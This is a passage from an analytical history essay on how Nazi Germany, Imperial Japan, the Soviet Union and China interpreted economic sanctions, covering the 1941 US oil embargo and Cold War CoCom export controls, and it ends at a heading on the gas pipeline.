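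The Four-Year Plan of 1936, under Hermann Göring, turned this into policy. According to Mulder, it aimed to make Germany independent in fuel within eighteen months and ready for a war of conquest within four years. The fuel was to come from coal, which the chemical company IG Farben reacted with hydrogen under heat and great pressure to make a liquid substitute for oil. The process used so much energy that it made little commercial sense, but it suited a country that had plenty of coal and expected to lose its oil imports.

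By 1939 Hitler was describing conquest as protection against hunger. Mulder quotes him as telling Carl Burckhardt, the Swiss diplomat who was the League's commissioner in Danzig, "I need Ukraine, so that they cannot again starve us out". *Aus den Erinnerungen an eine politische Mission* (Burckhardt 1960) reprints the report that Burckhardt gave British and French officials two days after the 11 August meeting. The report does not include that sentence, but it expresses the same idea, and it is better evidence than his later recollections. According to the report, Hitler said that Germany's last two harvests had been excellent, but that the soil would one day give out like a doped body. If the power that ruled the seas could blockade Germany, it was his duty to let his people live off their own land. For that he needed space in the East, and he would sooner lose two million men in battle than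 more to hunger.

Hitler knew that Burckhardt would pass this on, and a need for grain would sound better in London than a wish for empire. But he had also raised the need for food in a secret meeting with his commanders on 23 May 1939. The minutes record him as saying that Danzig was not the real object and that Germany needed to extend its living space in the East and secure its food. He believed in the power of blockade and planned to use it against Britain, which he told the commanders would have to surrender once its own imports were cut off.

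Burckhardt thought that Hitler considered a war with the West unavoidable and wanted grain-producing land in the East so that he could fight it. On that view, the blockade Hitler feared was part of a war he intended to risk.

Germany feared that an embargo would strangle its economy, and this fear was partly justified. Britain did blockade Germany in September 1939, but only after Germany had invaded Poland. Germany had much less reason to fear strangulation in peacetime. In a forum on his book *The Economic Weapon*, published under the same title (Schaefer, Coates and colleagues, 2022), Mulder writes that British and French planners considering sanctions against Hitler and Mussolini between 1933 and 1938 often ruled out embargoes on materials for industries that employed many people, such as textiles. They worried that mass unemployment would bring the communists to power.

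### Would they have gone to war anyway?

Mulder's critics object that both regimes wanted conquest for its own sake. Jentleson doubts that Mussolini would have been much less likely to invade Ethiopia without the threat of sanctions, because he had wanted a new Italian empire since his first years in power. The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?* also attributes the invasion to long-standing Fascist ambitions in Africa.

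The historian Liane Hewitt, in Schaefer and colleagues' forum, cites Henry Cord Meyer's 1955 book, which showed that the wartime blockade had already turned German ambitions towards a self-sufficient bloc in central Europe. Germany's fear of blockade was therefore older than Article 16. Rhode, in *Book Review*, thinks Mulder underestimates how badly the blockade affected food supplies in Germany and its allies. If Rhode is right, the German fear was better founded than Mulder allows.

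Mulder's reply accepts that Meyer came first, but argues that the visions of German writers differed widely from the policies of governments, which mixed plans for a continental bloc with continued trade overseas. He says the turn to the continent came partly from the growing needs of the Nazi state and its armed forces. That supports his critics, because it means that preparing for war had made Germany more vulnerable to a blockade.

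Mulder's reply does not address the charge that the regimes wanted conquest anyway, but he largely concedes it elsewhere. He told ChinaTalk that war with Nazi Germany was "probably inevitable at some point". In a Hoover Institution interview he said that the threat of sanctions "merely accelerated the timetable for aggression" that these powers were already considering. Hewitt draws a stronger claim from the book, that states shut out of the world market had essentially no alternative to conquest. The evidence supports the more modest claim Mulder made in the Hoover interview.

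Mulder attributes the acceleration to "temporal claustrophobia", a term he borrows from the historian Christopher Clark. It describes leaders' feeling that they are running out of time to act. Hitler told Burckhardt that if he had to fight, he would rather do it today than tomorrow, but he gave that as a general preference and did not tie it to Germany's stocks of food or fuel. Mulder also finds the feeling among Chinese Nationalists in 1937, who feared that Japan would grow stronger every year, so an embargo is only one of the things that can produce it.

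Article 16 also applied only to states that went to war in breach of the League's rules, so a government with no such plans had much less reason to fear it. Germany could argue that it needed stockpiles and synthetic fuel because Britain and France bent those rules when it suited them, as Farrell acknowledges, and because the Royal Navy could impose a blockade in any war, whoever started it, but this would not justify invading Poland.

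Fear of blockade helps explain how and where Germany fought. Mulder argues that full self-sufficiency required conquest, and that pursuing it made the war more aggressive, even genocidal, because the regime wanted land for food and raw materials. But secure supplies were not enough for Hitler. From 1939 to 1941 the Soviet Union sold Germany grain and oil that the British navy could not intercept, and he still invaded it. A defender of Mulder could answer that Hitler also wanted to escape dependence on Stalin.

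## How did Japan read the American embargoes of 1938 to 1941?

The United States imposed an oil embargo on Japan in stages, while Japan was fighting the war of conquest it had begun in China in 1937, whereas the League never imposed the one that Italy and Germany feared. The Japanese government called the early measures unfriendly. In the autumn of 1940 its diplomats warned that people in Japan expected all trade to stop, and a year later its leaders were working out how many months of fuel they had left. For most of that time, Japan's leaders feared ruin more than an American attack.

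Japan was vulnerable to an American oil embargo. In *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), a study for the US Army War College, Jeffrey Record estimates that Japan imported 90% of its oil and bought at least three quarters of those imports from the United States.

### Aircraft, know-how and aviation fuel

On 1 July 1938 the State Department told American aircraft makers and exporters that it strongly opposed sales to countries whose forces bombed civilians, as Japan's were doing in China. This "moral embargo" relied on persuasion, but it ended the export of aircraft to Japan, according to *Relations With Japan 1938-1940*, a State Department history. Washington could not easily go further, because a 1911 commercial treaty ruled out retaliation against Japanese trade. In July 1939 Washington gave the six months' notice required to end the treaty.

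The United States gave only the bombing as its reason. If Tokyo had taken this at face value, it could have tried to recover its supply of aircraft by ending the bombing. But Japanese aircraft were still bombing Chongqing, the Chinese wartime capital, in August 1941.

In December 1939 the State Department extended the moral embargo to plans, plants, manufacturing rights and technical information for making aviation gasoline, as the Gisborne Herald's *U.S. Moral Embargo* (1939) reported. This was technology denial in the strict sense, because Japan could still buy American aviation gasoline but American firms would no longer help it make its own. Japan was left dependent on a supplier that had just begun to withhold goods and technology from it.

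Japan's economic planning is the best guide to how it read the moral embargoes, the first American steps. When they began, the government already expected foreign suppliers to fail it. Teiichi Suzuki (1941), in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, told the Emperor that he had been trying to end Japan's dependence on foreign supplies since the war in China began. He was preparing for a worst case that he expected "sooner or later". *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history by Louis Morton, traces the idea back further, to an army programme that became government policy in 1936 and called for expansion into south-east Asia to secure raw materials.

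In July 1940, after the fall of France, Congress gave President Roosevelt the power to restrict exports in the interest of national defence. By the end of the month he had banned the sale of aviation gasoline outside the Western Hemisphere and required licences for the best grade of scrap iron. In the wire report *Resented by Japan* (1940), a Tokyo spokesman dismissed the official reason as a pretext and called the gasoline ban an unfriendly act meant to put economic pressure on Japan. He added that losing American oil would have no effect on Japanese military operations, but a year later the same government was secretly telling the Emperor that it would.

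Washington replied that the restrictions were a military necessity and not directed against any particular country, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Explanation to Japan* (1940). Tokyo was right to doubt this. On 28 June the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, had told two allied diplomats, one of them representing Australia, that the United States had been putting economic pressure on Japan for a year. In *Mr R G Casey Minister to the United States*, Australia's minister in Washington, R. G. Casey, pieced together where the fuel controls came from. Japan had been trying to place large orders for aviation fuel, and American officials wrongly assumed that Japan was short of reserves. They decided on licensing without telling the State Department, and planned to grant licences for British countries but not for Japan or the Soviet Union.

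The ban was much looser than either government's language suggested, because it covered only the very high-grade fuel that American forces used. Charles Yost, a State Department official, counted 9.2 million barrels of gasoline that his department had licensed for Japan since the ban began, in a spring 1941 memorandum, *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*. That was nearly three times what the United States had sold Japan in all of 1940. Most of the licensed gasoline was good enough for aircraft or could easily be made so, and many applicants said openly that the Japanese army or navy would use it in aircraft. The department had also licensed about 22 million barrels of crude oil. Yost warned that Japan could soon become self-sufficient in gasoline for an indefinite period, and proposed cutting sales to pre-war levels.

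### The scrap ban and the notes of October 1940

On 26 September 1940 the United States announced, again citing national defence, that it would license exports of iron and steel scrap only to Britain and the Western Hemisphere. Japanese troops had entered northern Indochina, a French colony, earlier that week. On 27 September Japan announced the Tripartite Pact, its alliance with Germany and Italy.

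The Japanese Embassy protested in a note dated 7 October. Its case rested on which countries the ban affected. Japan had for years been the main buyer of American scrap, so a general ban was in practice a ban on sales to Japan. The July rule on gasoline had treated every country outside the Western Hemisphere alike, whereas this one exempted Britain by name. Given the state of the scrap market, Tokyo found it hard to believe that national defence was the only motive, and it therefore regarded the ban as "an unfriendly act".

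When the ambassador, Kensuke Horinouchi, delivered the note to Hull on 8 October, he also read out a statement, which the US State Department printed with Hull's record of the meeting. Horinouchi pointed out that, until 19 August, Washington had approved 99% of the applications to ship the best grade of scrap to Japan. A country that urgently needed its scrap for defence would hardly have approved nearly all of those exports and then banned every grade a few weeks later. The statement also went further than the note. Most of the goods Japan wanted from America now needed a licence, and the statement said the Japanese people naturally presumed that the system was a "precursor of severance of economic relations". It warned that future relations would be "unpredictable" if Washington added more restrictions.

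Hull gave two answers that don't fit together well. He said that only the United States could judge what its defence required, and that no country could let outsiders review its needs. But whenever Horinouchi mentioned scrap, Hull brought up Japan's injuries to American interests in China. He said it was unheard of for a country engaged in conquest to accuse a peaceful third country of an unfriendly act for not supplying it with "the necessary implements of war". This is a strong moral argument, but by making it Hull conceded Tokyo's point that the ban had to do with Japan's conduct and not only with American stocks of scrap.

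The note describes an unfriendly act, while the statement's warning of a complete break comes closer to containment. Horinouchi attributed the second reading to the public, which let him give the warning without committing his government to it.

His government was acting on it all the same. Suzuki reported that Japan had bought 660 million yen's worth of critical materials from late 1940 onwards. In the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941), his officials explained that they had bought as much as they could from Britain and America before relations broke down. The country's gold, ships and storage space limited how much they could buy. These purchases are better evidence than the protest, because they used up scarce gold. The record gasoline orders that alarmed Yost are consistent with this stockpiling.

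Washington kept adding restrictions, as Tokyo had predicted. The State Department's *Economic measures by the United States affecting trade with Japan* lists nineteen presidential orders and proclamations between 10 December 1940 and 28 May 1941. According to Record, the restrictions covered iron ore and steel in December, copper, brass, zinc and nickel soon afterwards, and then something new almost every week. Most of these materials were scarce because the United States was rearming, so it would have been hard for Tokyo to tell whether the Americans were running short or closing down trade.

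American officials kept oil off the list because they thought a full embargo might start a war. Joseph Grew, the US ambassador in Tokyo, warned on 12 September 1940 that Japan would regard a drastic embargo on oil as a sanction and would probably retaliate. He expected a sudden strike by the army or navy, perhaps without the government's knowledge. He nonetheless thought that only a show of force, and a willingness to use it, would restrain Japan.

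### How a freeze became an oil embargo

In June 1941 Japan's talks with the Dutch East Indies, the other convenient source of oil, broke down. The Dutch colonial government did not want to supply an ally of Germany, which had occupied the Netherlands. On 2 July an Imperial Conference, a formal meeting of ministers and service chiefs before the Emperor, approved a move into southern Indochina. According to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a Japanese study written after the war from the navy's standpoint, the government hoped bases there would frighten the Dutch into selling oil.

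Roosevelt knew roughly what Japan was planning, because American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. On 24 July he offered Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if it would leave the colony neutral. He also hinted to the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, that he might stop oil sales. Japan went ahead, and on 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, against the advice of his chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark. Britain and the Dutch East Indies followed.

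The freeze still allowed oil sales to Japan, but each cargo needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to spend frozen dollars. Roosevelt told a cabinet colleague that this was a "noose around Japan's neck" which he would jerk now and then. Record concludes that he meant oil to keep flowing in smaller amounts. Roosevelt had said in October 1940 that a complete cut-off would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies, and he repeated this two days after the freeze.

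Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, and Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury secretary, were responsible for issuing the permissions, but they refused every Japanese application. Both had wanted harsh sanctions for years. Acheson later wrote that they had recognised the danger of provoking an attack but felt that "no rational Japanese" could expect one to bring anything but disaster. The historian Jonathan Utley, whom Record quotes, says such officials thought a strong policy would prevent war.

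When Roosevelt returned in August from a meeting with Churchill, he found that no oil was going to Japan, and he let the ban stand. Record is not sure why. Roosevelt may have thought that lifting it would look like a retreat, or that Japan would move south anyway and should have less fuel when it did. He also needed the support of the cabinet's hardliners for his policy in Europe. It may be too generous to say that his subordinates misled him, since he had threatened an oil embargo himself and only had to leave in place the one others had imposed.

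Nobody in Tokyo could see any of this. Japanese leaders knew that Roosevelt had spoken of stopping oil unless their troops left Indochina, that the troops had stayed, and that the oil had stopped, so they saw the embargo as a threat carried out. Even after the war, Japanese officers could not agree on when it had begun. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* dates the embargo on aviation gasoline to 1 August and a general embargo to 17 August, but its chronology lists a joint gasoline embargo by America, Britain and the Dutch on 8 October.

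Japanese accounts also differ on whether the leaders expected the embargo. According to a companion study, *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, it was a "complete surprise" to the government and the high command. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* says both put the chance of a break in economic relations at even or less. If they thought the chance was close to even, they could hardly have been completely surprised. The policy of 2 July also ordered preparations for war with Britain and America, partly because its drafters saw signs that Washington might respond strongly.

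### Counting the months

Three days after the freeze, the Cabinet Planning Board listed how soon Japan would need fresh supplies for operations if Britain, America and the Dutch all stopped selling. The country had about four to six months of crude oil, one to five months of aviation gasoline, six weeks of heavy oil and ten days of light oil. These figures excluded stocks held by the armed forces. Suzuki concluded that Japan had to make its final decision without hesitation.

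The navy's first response was more cautious. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted it could win a sweeping victory in that time. Morton reports that Nagano advised dropping the alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with the United States. The army disagreed on both the oil and the alliance.

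Nagano (1941) asked for a deadline in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* on 6 September. He argued that waiting was dangerous because Japan's stocks of oil and other war materials were shrinking daily, and because American forces in the Far East were growing so fast that Japan would find it hard to oppose them by the second half of 1942. "Wasting time now can prove disastrous for the Empire," he said. He still called for every effort to avoid a war, and he admitted that Japan had no means of invading America or breaking its will to fight. But if war was coming, he wanted it while Japan could still seize the oilfields. The embargo explains only part of this closing window, because the American build-up would have continued without it.

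Suzuki told the same meeting that "total economic rupture" with America and Britain was weakening Japan day by day, and that its liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, however strictly it rationed civilians. Nagano's estimate was a year and a half, and Record gives 18 to 24 months of normal consumption. The estimates differ partly because they assumed different amounts of fighting.

These speeches need to be read with some caution. The cabinet and the high command had made the real decision three days earlier, at a Liaison Conference without the Emperor, so Nagano and Suzuki were arguing for something already settled. But the alarm about oil was not invented for the occasion, since the Planning Board had made similar calculations in July.

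*Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* gives the fuller figures that Suzuki presented to another Liaison Conference on 30 October. He assumed a war beginning in December, a stock of 8.4 million tons of oil in Japan, and growing output from captured oilfields. The consumption column below is calculated from his figures by subtraction. The last column, also calculated by subtraction, shows what would happen if Japan received no captured oil in the same war.

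| Year of war | Oil from captured fields (million tons) | Implied consumption (million tons) | Stock at year's end (million tons) | Stock without captured fields (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 | 1.70 |
| Second | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 | Gone after about four months |
| Third | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 | None |

Even in its optimistic version, the plan left Japan with about eleven days' worth of oil at the end of the second year of war. If Japan waited until March 1942 while still using oil, Suzuki expected it to run short halfway through the second year and have to stop fighting. He also underestimated how many ships Japan would lose. The figures are poor support for starting a war, but they explain why ministers thought Japan would lose if it postponed one.

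The decision of 6 September 1941 gives the foreign threat as its first reason for preparing to fight, but English translations describe that threat differently. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* refers to the "aggressive actions" of America, Britain and the Netherlands, while the Tokyo war crimes trial's version, *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941* (1941), uses "hostile attitude". The first phrase suggests a country under attack and the second a country that is merely unwelcome, so the wording alone is weak evidence of how Japanese leaders saw the threat.

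Nomura, the ambassador in Washington, described Japan's fear most precisely. He reported on 3 September that if the Americans kept up their economic pressure and refrained from fighting, they could "accomplish the objective of war against Japan without bloodshed". He wanted an agreement, so he had no reason to exaggerate the threat. Two months later Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, told colleagues he feared Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it "just sat tight".

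### A deadline and a temporary accord

On 6 September the leaders also agreed that if diplomacy offered no prospect of success by early October, they would decide on war. Morton notes that Tojo, then war minister, took the Japanese phrase as a decision to fight, but that the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, apparently did not. Konoe wanted to meet Roosevelt in person. The Americans would not agree to a meeting until the two governments had settled the main issues, and the hardest of these was China, not oil. Washington wanted Japanese troops out of China, while Japan's minimum demands of 6 September included an end to American and British help for Chiang Kai-shek's Chinese government.

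The disagreement came into the open at a meeting at Konoe's house on 12 October, for which minutes survive. Tojo said that keeping troops in China was the greatest difficulty and that the dispute would "of course" be solved if Japan accepted the American demands. Konoe preferred to keep negotiating, and said that if the others insisted on war he could not take responsibility for it. Tojo reminded him that he had agreed to the decision of 6 September. Konoe answered that it applied only when the talks became utterly hopeless. The navy minister left the choice to Konoe. The cabinet resigned four days later.

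The Emperor appointed Tojo prime minister and had him instructed to reconsider the whole question without regard to the September decision. From 23 to 30 October the new cabinet and the high command worked through a list of questions, including whether Japan could hold out by making more synthetic oil. They considered enduring the embargo even if the talks failed, attacking at once, or continuing to negotiate with a deadline, and chose the last. Suzuki told the Imperial Conference of 5 November that maintaining the status quo with synthetic oil was next to impossible.

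The Liaison Conference's *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941) gave foreign policy reasons to wait until March 1942, when the Soviet Union would be weaker and Britain more stretched, but concluded that an offensive would be militarily "absolutely impossible" by then. America and its partners had enlarged their air forces in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies by more than 10% in two months, and were sending about 4,000 soldiers a month to the Philippines and Malaya. The conference therefore set early December as the latest date to start the war.

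The conference also concluded that Washington was dragging out the talks until its forces were ready. This was largely correct. General Leonard Gerow, the US Army's head of war plans, argued that even a temporary peace would give American planners time to finish defensive preparations in the Philippines. But he wanted time in order to avoid a war with Japan, while the Japanese took the delay as proof that diplomacy was useless. The British ambassador in Tokyo, Robert Craigie, also cabled London in October that the Americans were playing for time and that it would be foolish to miss the chance of a settlement.

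On 20 November Nomura delivered what Tokyo regarded as its last offer. Neither country would make any new armed advance in south-east Asia or the South Pacific, and Japan would move its troops from southern to northern Indochina. In return the United States would restore trade, supply oil, help Japan get materials from the Dutch East Indies and do nothing to hinder peace between Japan and China. Hull took the last condition to mean cutting off aid to Chiang. He thought accepting the offer would be "virtually a surrender", and he knew from intercepted messages that no better one would follow.

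American officials spent the next few days drafting a temporary accord that would have bought time with minor concessions. Stark and Gerow supported it. At a meeting on 25 November, Hull and the heads of the army and navy departments generally favoured it too, although Hull doubted that it would hold Japan back for long. Chiang protested bitterly, Churchill backed him in a cable, and Washington dropped the idea. Hull told the Japanese on 27 November that the American public could not overlook Japan sending more troops to Indochina while it asked America for gasoline.

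On 26 November Hull had given Nomura a broader statement of American terms instead. Under these terms, Japan would withdraw from China and Indochina and support no Chinese government but Chiang's. Japan's ambassadors thought the terms would also practically nullify its alliance with Germany. Hull told them that the statement was only a proposal and that he did not insist on immediate withdrawal. But Tokyo took it as final, and *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* describes it as a demand for "complete submission", including withdrawal from Manchuria, which Japan had seized from China in 1931.

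Japan's leaders were guessing when they took American references to China to include Manchuria. At the Imperial Conference of 1 December, the president of the Privy Council, Yoshimichi Hara, asked whether the Americans included Manchuria when they spoke of China. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, replied that the Americans had recognised Manchuria in April and had not discussed it since. He believed it was included but was not sure. The government could have telegraphed Nomura to ask. Hara nonetheless concluded that giving way would wipe out everything Japan had won since its war with China in 1894.

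Hull's note did not set the war in motion, because the fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor left the Kuril Islands on 26 November, before Tokyo had read it. The fleet could still have turned back if the talks had succeeded, but the note settled the argument among Japan's leaders. Most of the evidence that they read the embargo as preparation for an attack on Japan also comes from these last days. On 1 December Nagano told the Emperor that the British and Americans had obviously already decided to fight. But he was then asking for permission to attack them, and two days later Nomura cabled from Washington that the Americans were still eager for peace.

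Nomura was right that Washington wanted to avoid a Pacific war. Roosevelt, Stark and the army's leaders all regarded Germany as the greater danger. The fear of economic strangulation was much better founded. Record estimates that the freeze, together with the British and Dutch measures, destroyed between half and three quarters of Japan's foreign trade. By the autumn, Washington was demanding more than a withdrawal from Indochina in return for lifting the freeze. Record also points out that if Japan gave up China to get its oil back, it would depend on American oil again, and nothing would stop Washington from demanding that it give up Manchuria or Korea next.

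### Did the embargo cause the war?

Much of the evidence suggests that the embargo was incidental to an advance Japan had already chosen. Morton describes an expansion programme dating from 1936. By January 1941, when American oil was still plentiful, Japanese pilots were photographing the coast of Malaya, officials were printing occupation currency, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had told his staff to study an attack on Pearl Harbor. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze on Japanese assets, the Imperial Conference resolved that the possibility of war with Britain and America would not deter Japan.

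Yet Japan was still far from having a plan for that war. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, the navy had made only an extremely rough study of total war against Britain and America by March 1941. The services first agreed on a strategy for fighting America, Britain and the Dutch together in mid-August. The navy requisitioned some 40,000 tons of shipping in April and 490,000 on 1 September. Military preparations therefore quickened after the freeze, and the leaders constantly referred to oil in their explanations. Japanese officers writing after defeat had an interest in showing that America had forced Japan to act, but the Planning Board's report of 29 July was written before that motive existed.

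Record holds that Japanese pride and the threat of economic destruction drove the decision for war, and that the embargo "provoked rather than cowed" Japan. He also calls Japanese aggression the root cause and thinks that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. These claims are easier to reconcile if the embargo set the date of a war that Japan's ambitions had already made likely. But the embargo matters more if war could have been avoided, and Record does not show that it couldn't.

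Copeland's theory of trade expectations fits the sequence, since Japan's leaders turned to war once they expected never to buy American oil again. The theory is less able to explain why they expected this. Japan lost its oil because it kept taking territory, and with each move towards self-sufficiency, the last of them into southern Indochina, it lost more of its foreign supply. Hull's complaint to Horinouchi is therefore still persuasive. Japan could have avoided economic strangulation by stopping, even if stopping had become humiliating by the time it was necessary.

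The embargo probably changed the minds of the navy's leaders, who had been the most reluctant to go to war. The army had wanted the southern advance all along, but the navy would have to fight the Americans, and its leaders knew their chances were poor. Yamamoto wrote that autumn that Japan must not start a war with so little chance of success, and at the end of July Nagano was still recommending an agreement. With a secure supply of fuel, the navy could have kept objecting. But its oil was running down and each month of delay weakened the fleet, and by September Nagano himself was pressing for a decision.

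Under a partial embargo, only the American military build-up would have put Japan under time pressure, and Nagano estimated that Japan had until the second half of 1942. Yost's plan to hold sales to pre-war levels would have denied Japan a surplus without setting a date when its oil would run out. The delay might have mattered, because the Liaison Conference planned on the expectation that Germany would defeat the Soviet Union. On 13 November Nomura begged his government to wait a month or two until the course of the world war became clearer. The Red Army began to push the Germans back from Moscow in the first week of December, as the Japanese carriers were approaching Hawaii.

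## How did the Soviet Union and China read four decades of CoCom controls?

Soviet and Chinese leaders mostly read CoCom as containment. Although they called it a blockade, and Stalin accused the West of trying to strangle the socialist countries, they responded by building their own industries, copying Western machines, stealing what they could not buy and finding less scrupulous sellers. The Soviet Union lived with CoCom for four decades without going to war over it, whereas Japan went to war within five months of losing its oil. The case that Soviet leaders saw the controls as containment is weakest for 1981–83, when Washington was tightening them and the KGB, the Soviet security service, was looking for signs that NATO was about to launch a nuclear attack.

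### Lists and vetoes

The United States and its allies agreed to set up CoCom in 1949. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and nearly all of NATO. They never signed a treaty, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes an informal "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against communist trade. Delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of goods. In the early years, one list banned sales outright, another limited quantities, and a third only required members to monitor sales. Later the lists covered arms, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with military uses. Each government enforced them through its own export licences.

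Every CoCom decision needed unanimous consent, so the lists tended to include only what the most reluctant member would accept, and Washington kept a longer list of its own. A government that wanted to sell a listed item had to persuade all the others that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach an army.

From 1952 a sister committee, ChinCom, applied a stricter list to China, which was then fighting American troops in Korea. The stricter list was hard to defend after the fighting stopped, because the Soviet Union could buy many of the goods and pass them on to China. Britain dropped it in 1957 and other members soon followed. The United States kept a near-total embargo on China until 1971.

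### From Lend-Lease to two world markets

The United States cut supplies to the Soviet Union before CoCom existed. On 12 May 1945, days after Germany surrendered, President Truman signed an order ending deliveries under Lend-Lease, the programme through which the United States supplied its wartime allies. Officials applied the order so literally that some ships turned back at sea, and Washington had to reverse part of it. Stalin told Truman's envoy, Harry Hopkins, that the way it was done had been "unfortunate and even brutal", and that if the Americans meant to soften up the Russians by such pressure, it was a mistake.

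Russian histories have commonly treated the order as a surprise aimed at the Soviet Union. In *Lend-Lease in early post-war Soviet-American relations* (2018), Minkova argues that it was not directed solely at Moscow and that American officials had repeatedly warned Soviet ones, though she grants that the Americans acted imprudently. In a telegram of 30 May, published by the US State Department, an American diplomat reported telling the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the trouble came from Moscow's failure to accept a credit agreement. Molotov was still bargaining and asked for suggestions that might end the deadlock, whereas Stalin complained of an unfriendly act.

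Washington also kept its atomic knowledge secret, and a 1946 law stopped it from sharing that knowledge even with Britain. Stalin was alarmed more by the American bomb itself than by the secrecy. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, although he told a British journalist the next year that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had supplied.

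In 1952, with the Western embargo in full force, Stalin wrote in *Economic Problems of the USSR* that the Americans, British and French had imposed an economic blockade on the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, "thinking thereby to strangle them". He argued that it had backfired because the blockaded countries had formed a second world market beside the capitalist one and would soon need no imports from the West. Stalin thought the attempt to strangle these countries had failed, whereas Nagano had told the Emperor that Japan's oil was running out. In the next chapter, Stalin argued that the capitalist states were more likely to fight one another than to attack the Soviet Union.

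Stalin was writing for publication, shortly before a party congress, and had reason to sound confident. He had been less calm in private, telling East European leaders in January 1951 to be ready for war within a few years, according to a Romanian participant's notes. But China and the United States were already fighting in Korea, and NATO was rearming. He was partly right about the purpose of the embargo, since during the Korean War American officials did want to undermine the Soviet "war economy" as a whole, though their allies preferred a narrower list of controlled goods.

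After Stalin died and the Korean War ended, the allies' view prevailed, and CoCom members cut the lists heavily in August 1954 and again in 1958. Nikita Khrushchev treated the remaining controls as an obstacle to trade. He wrote to President Eisenhower in June 1958 proposing large Soviet purchases of American industrial equipment, and he liked to joke that buttons must be strategic goods because soldiers needed them to hold up their trousers.

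### China loses its other supplier

China had expected an embargo. Mao Zedong wrote in August 1949 that the Americans could blockade China for eight or ten years if they liked, by which time it would have solved all its problems. The stricter rules arrived when Chinese and American soldiers were already fighting, so China's leaders did not need the rules to judge whether Washington was hostile. China turned to Moscow for machinery and advice.

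On 18 July 1960 the Soviet Embassy in Beijing (1960) informed the Chinese government that Moscow was recalling all Soviet experts, including the military ones. It complained that Chinese officials had pressed the experts to discuss an anthology that contradicted the Soviet party's doctrine, had burned their technical documents, and were apparently spying on them. It added that Moscow had twice offered to recall the experts, and that the Chinese had asked for them to stay. Khrushchev (1960), in *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*, made the same point to the East German leadership that day.

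Beijing asked Moscow to reconsider withdrawing its experts. It later said that the Soviet Union had pulled out 1,390 of them and torn up 343 contracts within a month, leaving factories half built. Moscow had begun withholding nuclear help earlier. According to the Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*, Khrushchev decided in the spring of 1957 to help China make a nuclear weapon, but Soviet defence officials were soon ordered not to discuss military uses of radioactive materials with the Chinese. In 1959 Moscow declined to hand over a promised prototype bomb. China finished the work itself and tested a bomb in October 1964.

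Chinese leaders took the withdrawal of Soviet help as punishment for disobedience. It did them more immediate harm than CoCom, because they had designed their industry around that help and lost it within weeks. They also learned more from it, because a refusal from an ally is unexpected and changes the target's estimate of the other state's plans more than a refusal from an enemy does. Even so, China did not seriously fear a Soviet attack until the end of the decade, after Soviet divisions had moved up to the border, Soviet tanks had entered Czechoslovakia, and the two armies had fought over a river island in 1969.

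### Getting round the controls

The Soviet Union tried to obtain Western technology despite the controls. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western equipment, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers around the world were trying to steal technology, about sixty of them from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. The US Defense Department calculated from papers leaked by a Directorate T officer that this effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

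Moscow also looked for sellers whose governments were less strict. Japan's Toshiba Machine at first refused to supply advanced milling machines, then agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg delivered computer-controlled machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. American investigators uncovered the sale in 1987.

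During détente, the easing of East–West tension in the 1970s, Moscow could buy much Western technology openly. CoCom governments requested thousands of exceptions to the controls a year. The Nixon administration allowed Bryant Grinder, an American company, to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

The Soviet Union found it easier to get Western machines than to learn from them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Managers had quotas to meet and lost output whenever they stopped to install something new. Soviet chip engineers copied American designs that were out of date by the time the copies worked. At one chemical plant, managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve as "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise".

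Western officials meanwhile came to accept the argument of the Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon in 1976, that controls should protect the know-how to design and manufacture products more than the products themselves. The report raised concerns about even ordinary commercial computers, because using them would make Soviet engineers readier to exploit advanced technology. The United States lengthened its control list on this reasoning, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 gave it a reason to press its allies to adopt the longer list. Soviet units had driven into Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment.

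President Carter suspended sales of advanced technology and most grain, and CoCom largely stopped granting exceptions. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told *Pravda* in January 1980 that the United States was an unreliable partner. His government bought grain from Argentina instead, and President Reagan lifted the grain embargo in April 1981.

### The gas pipeline

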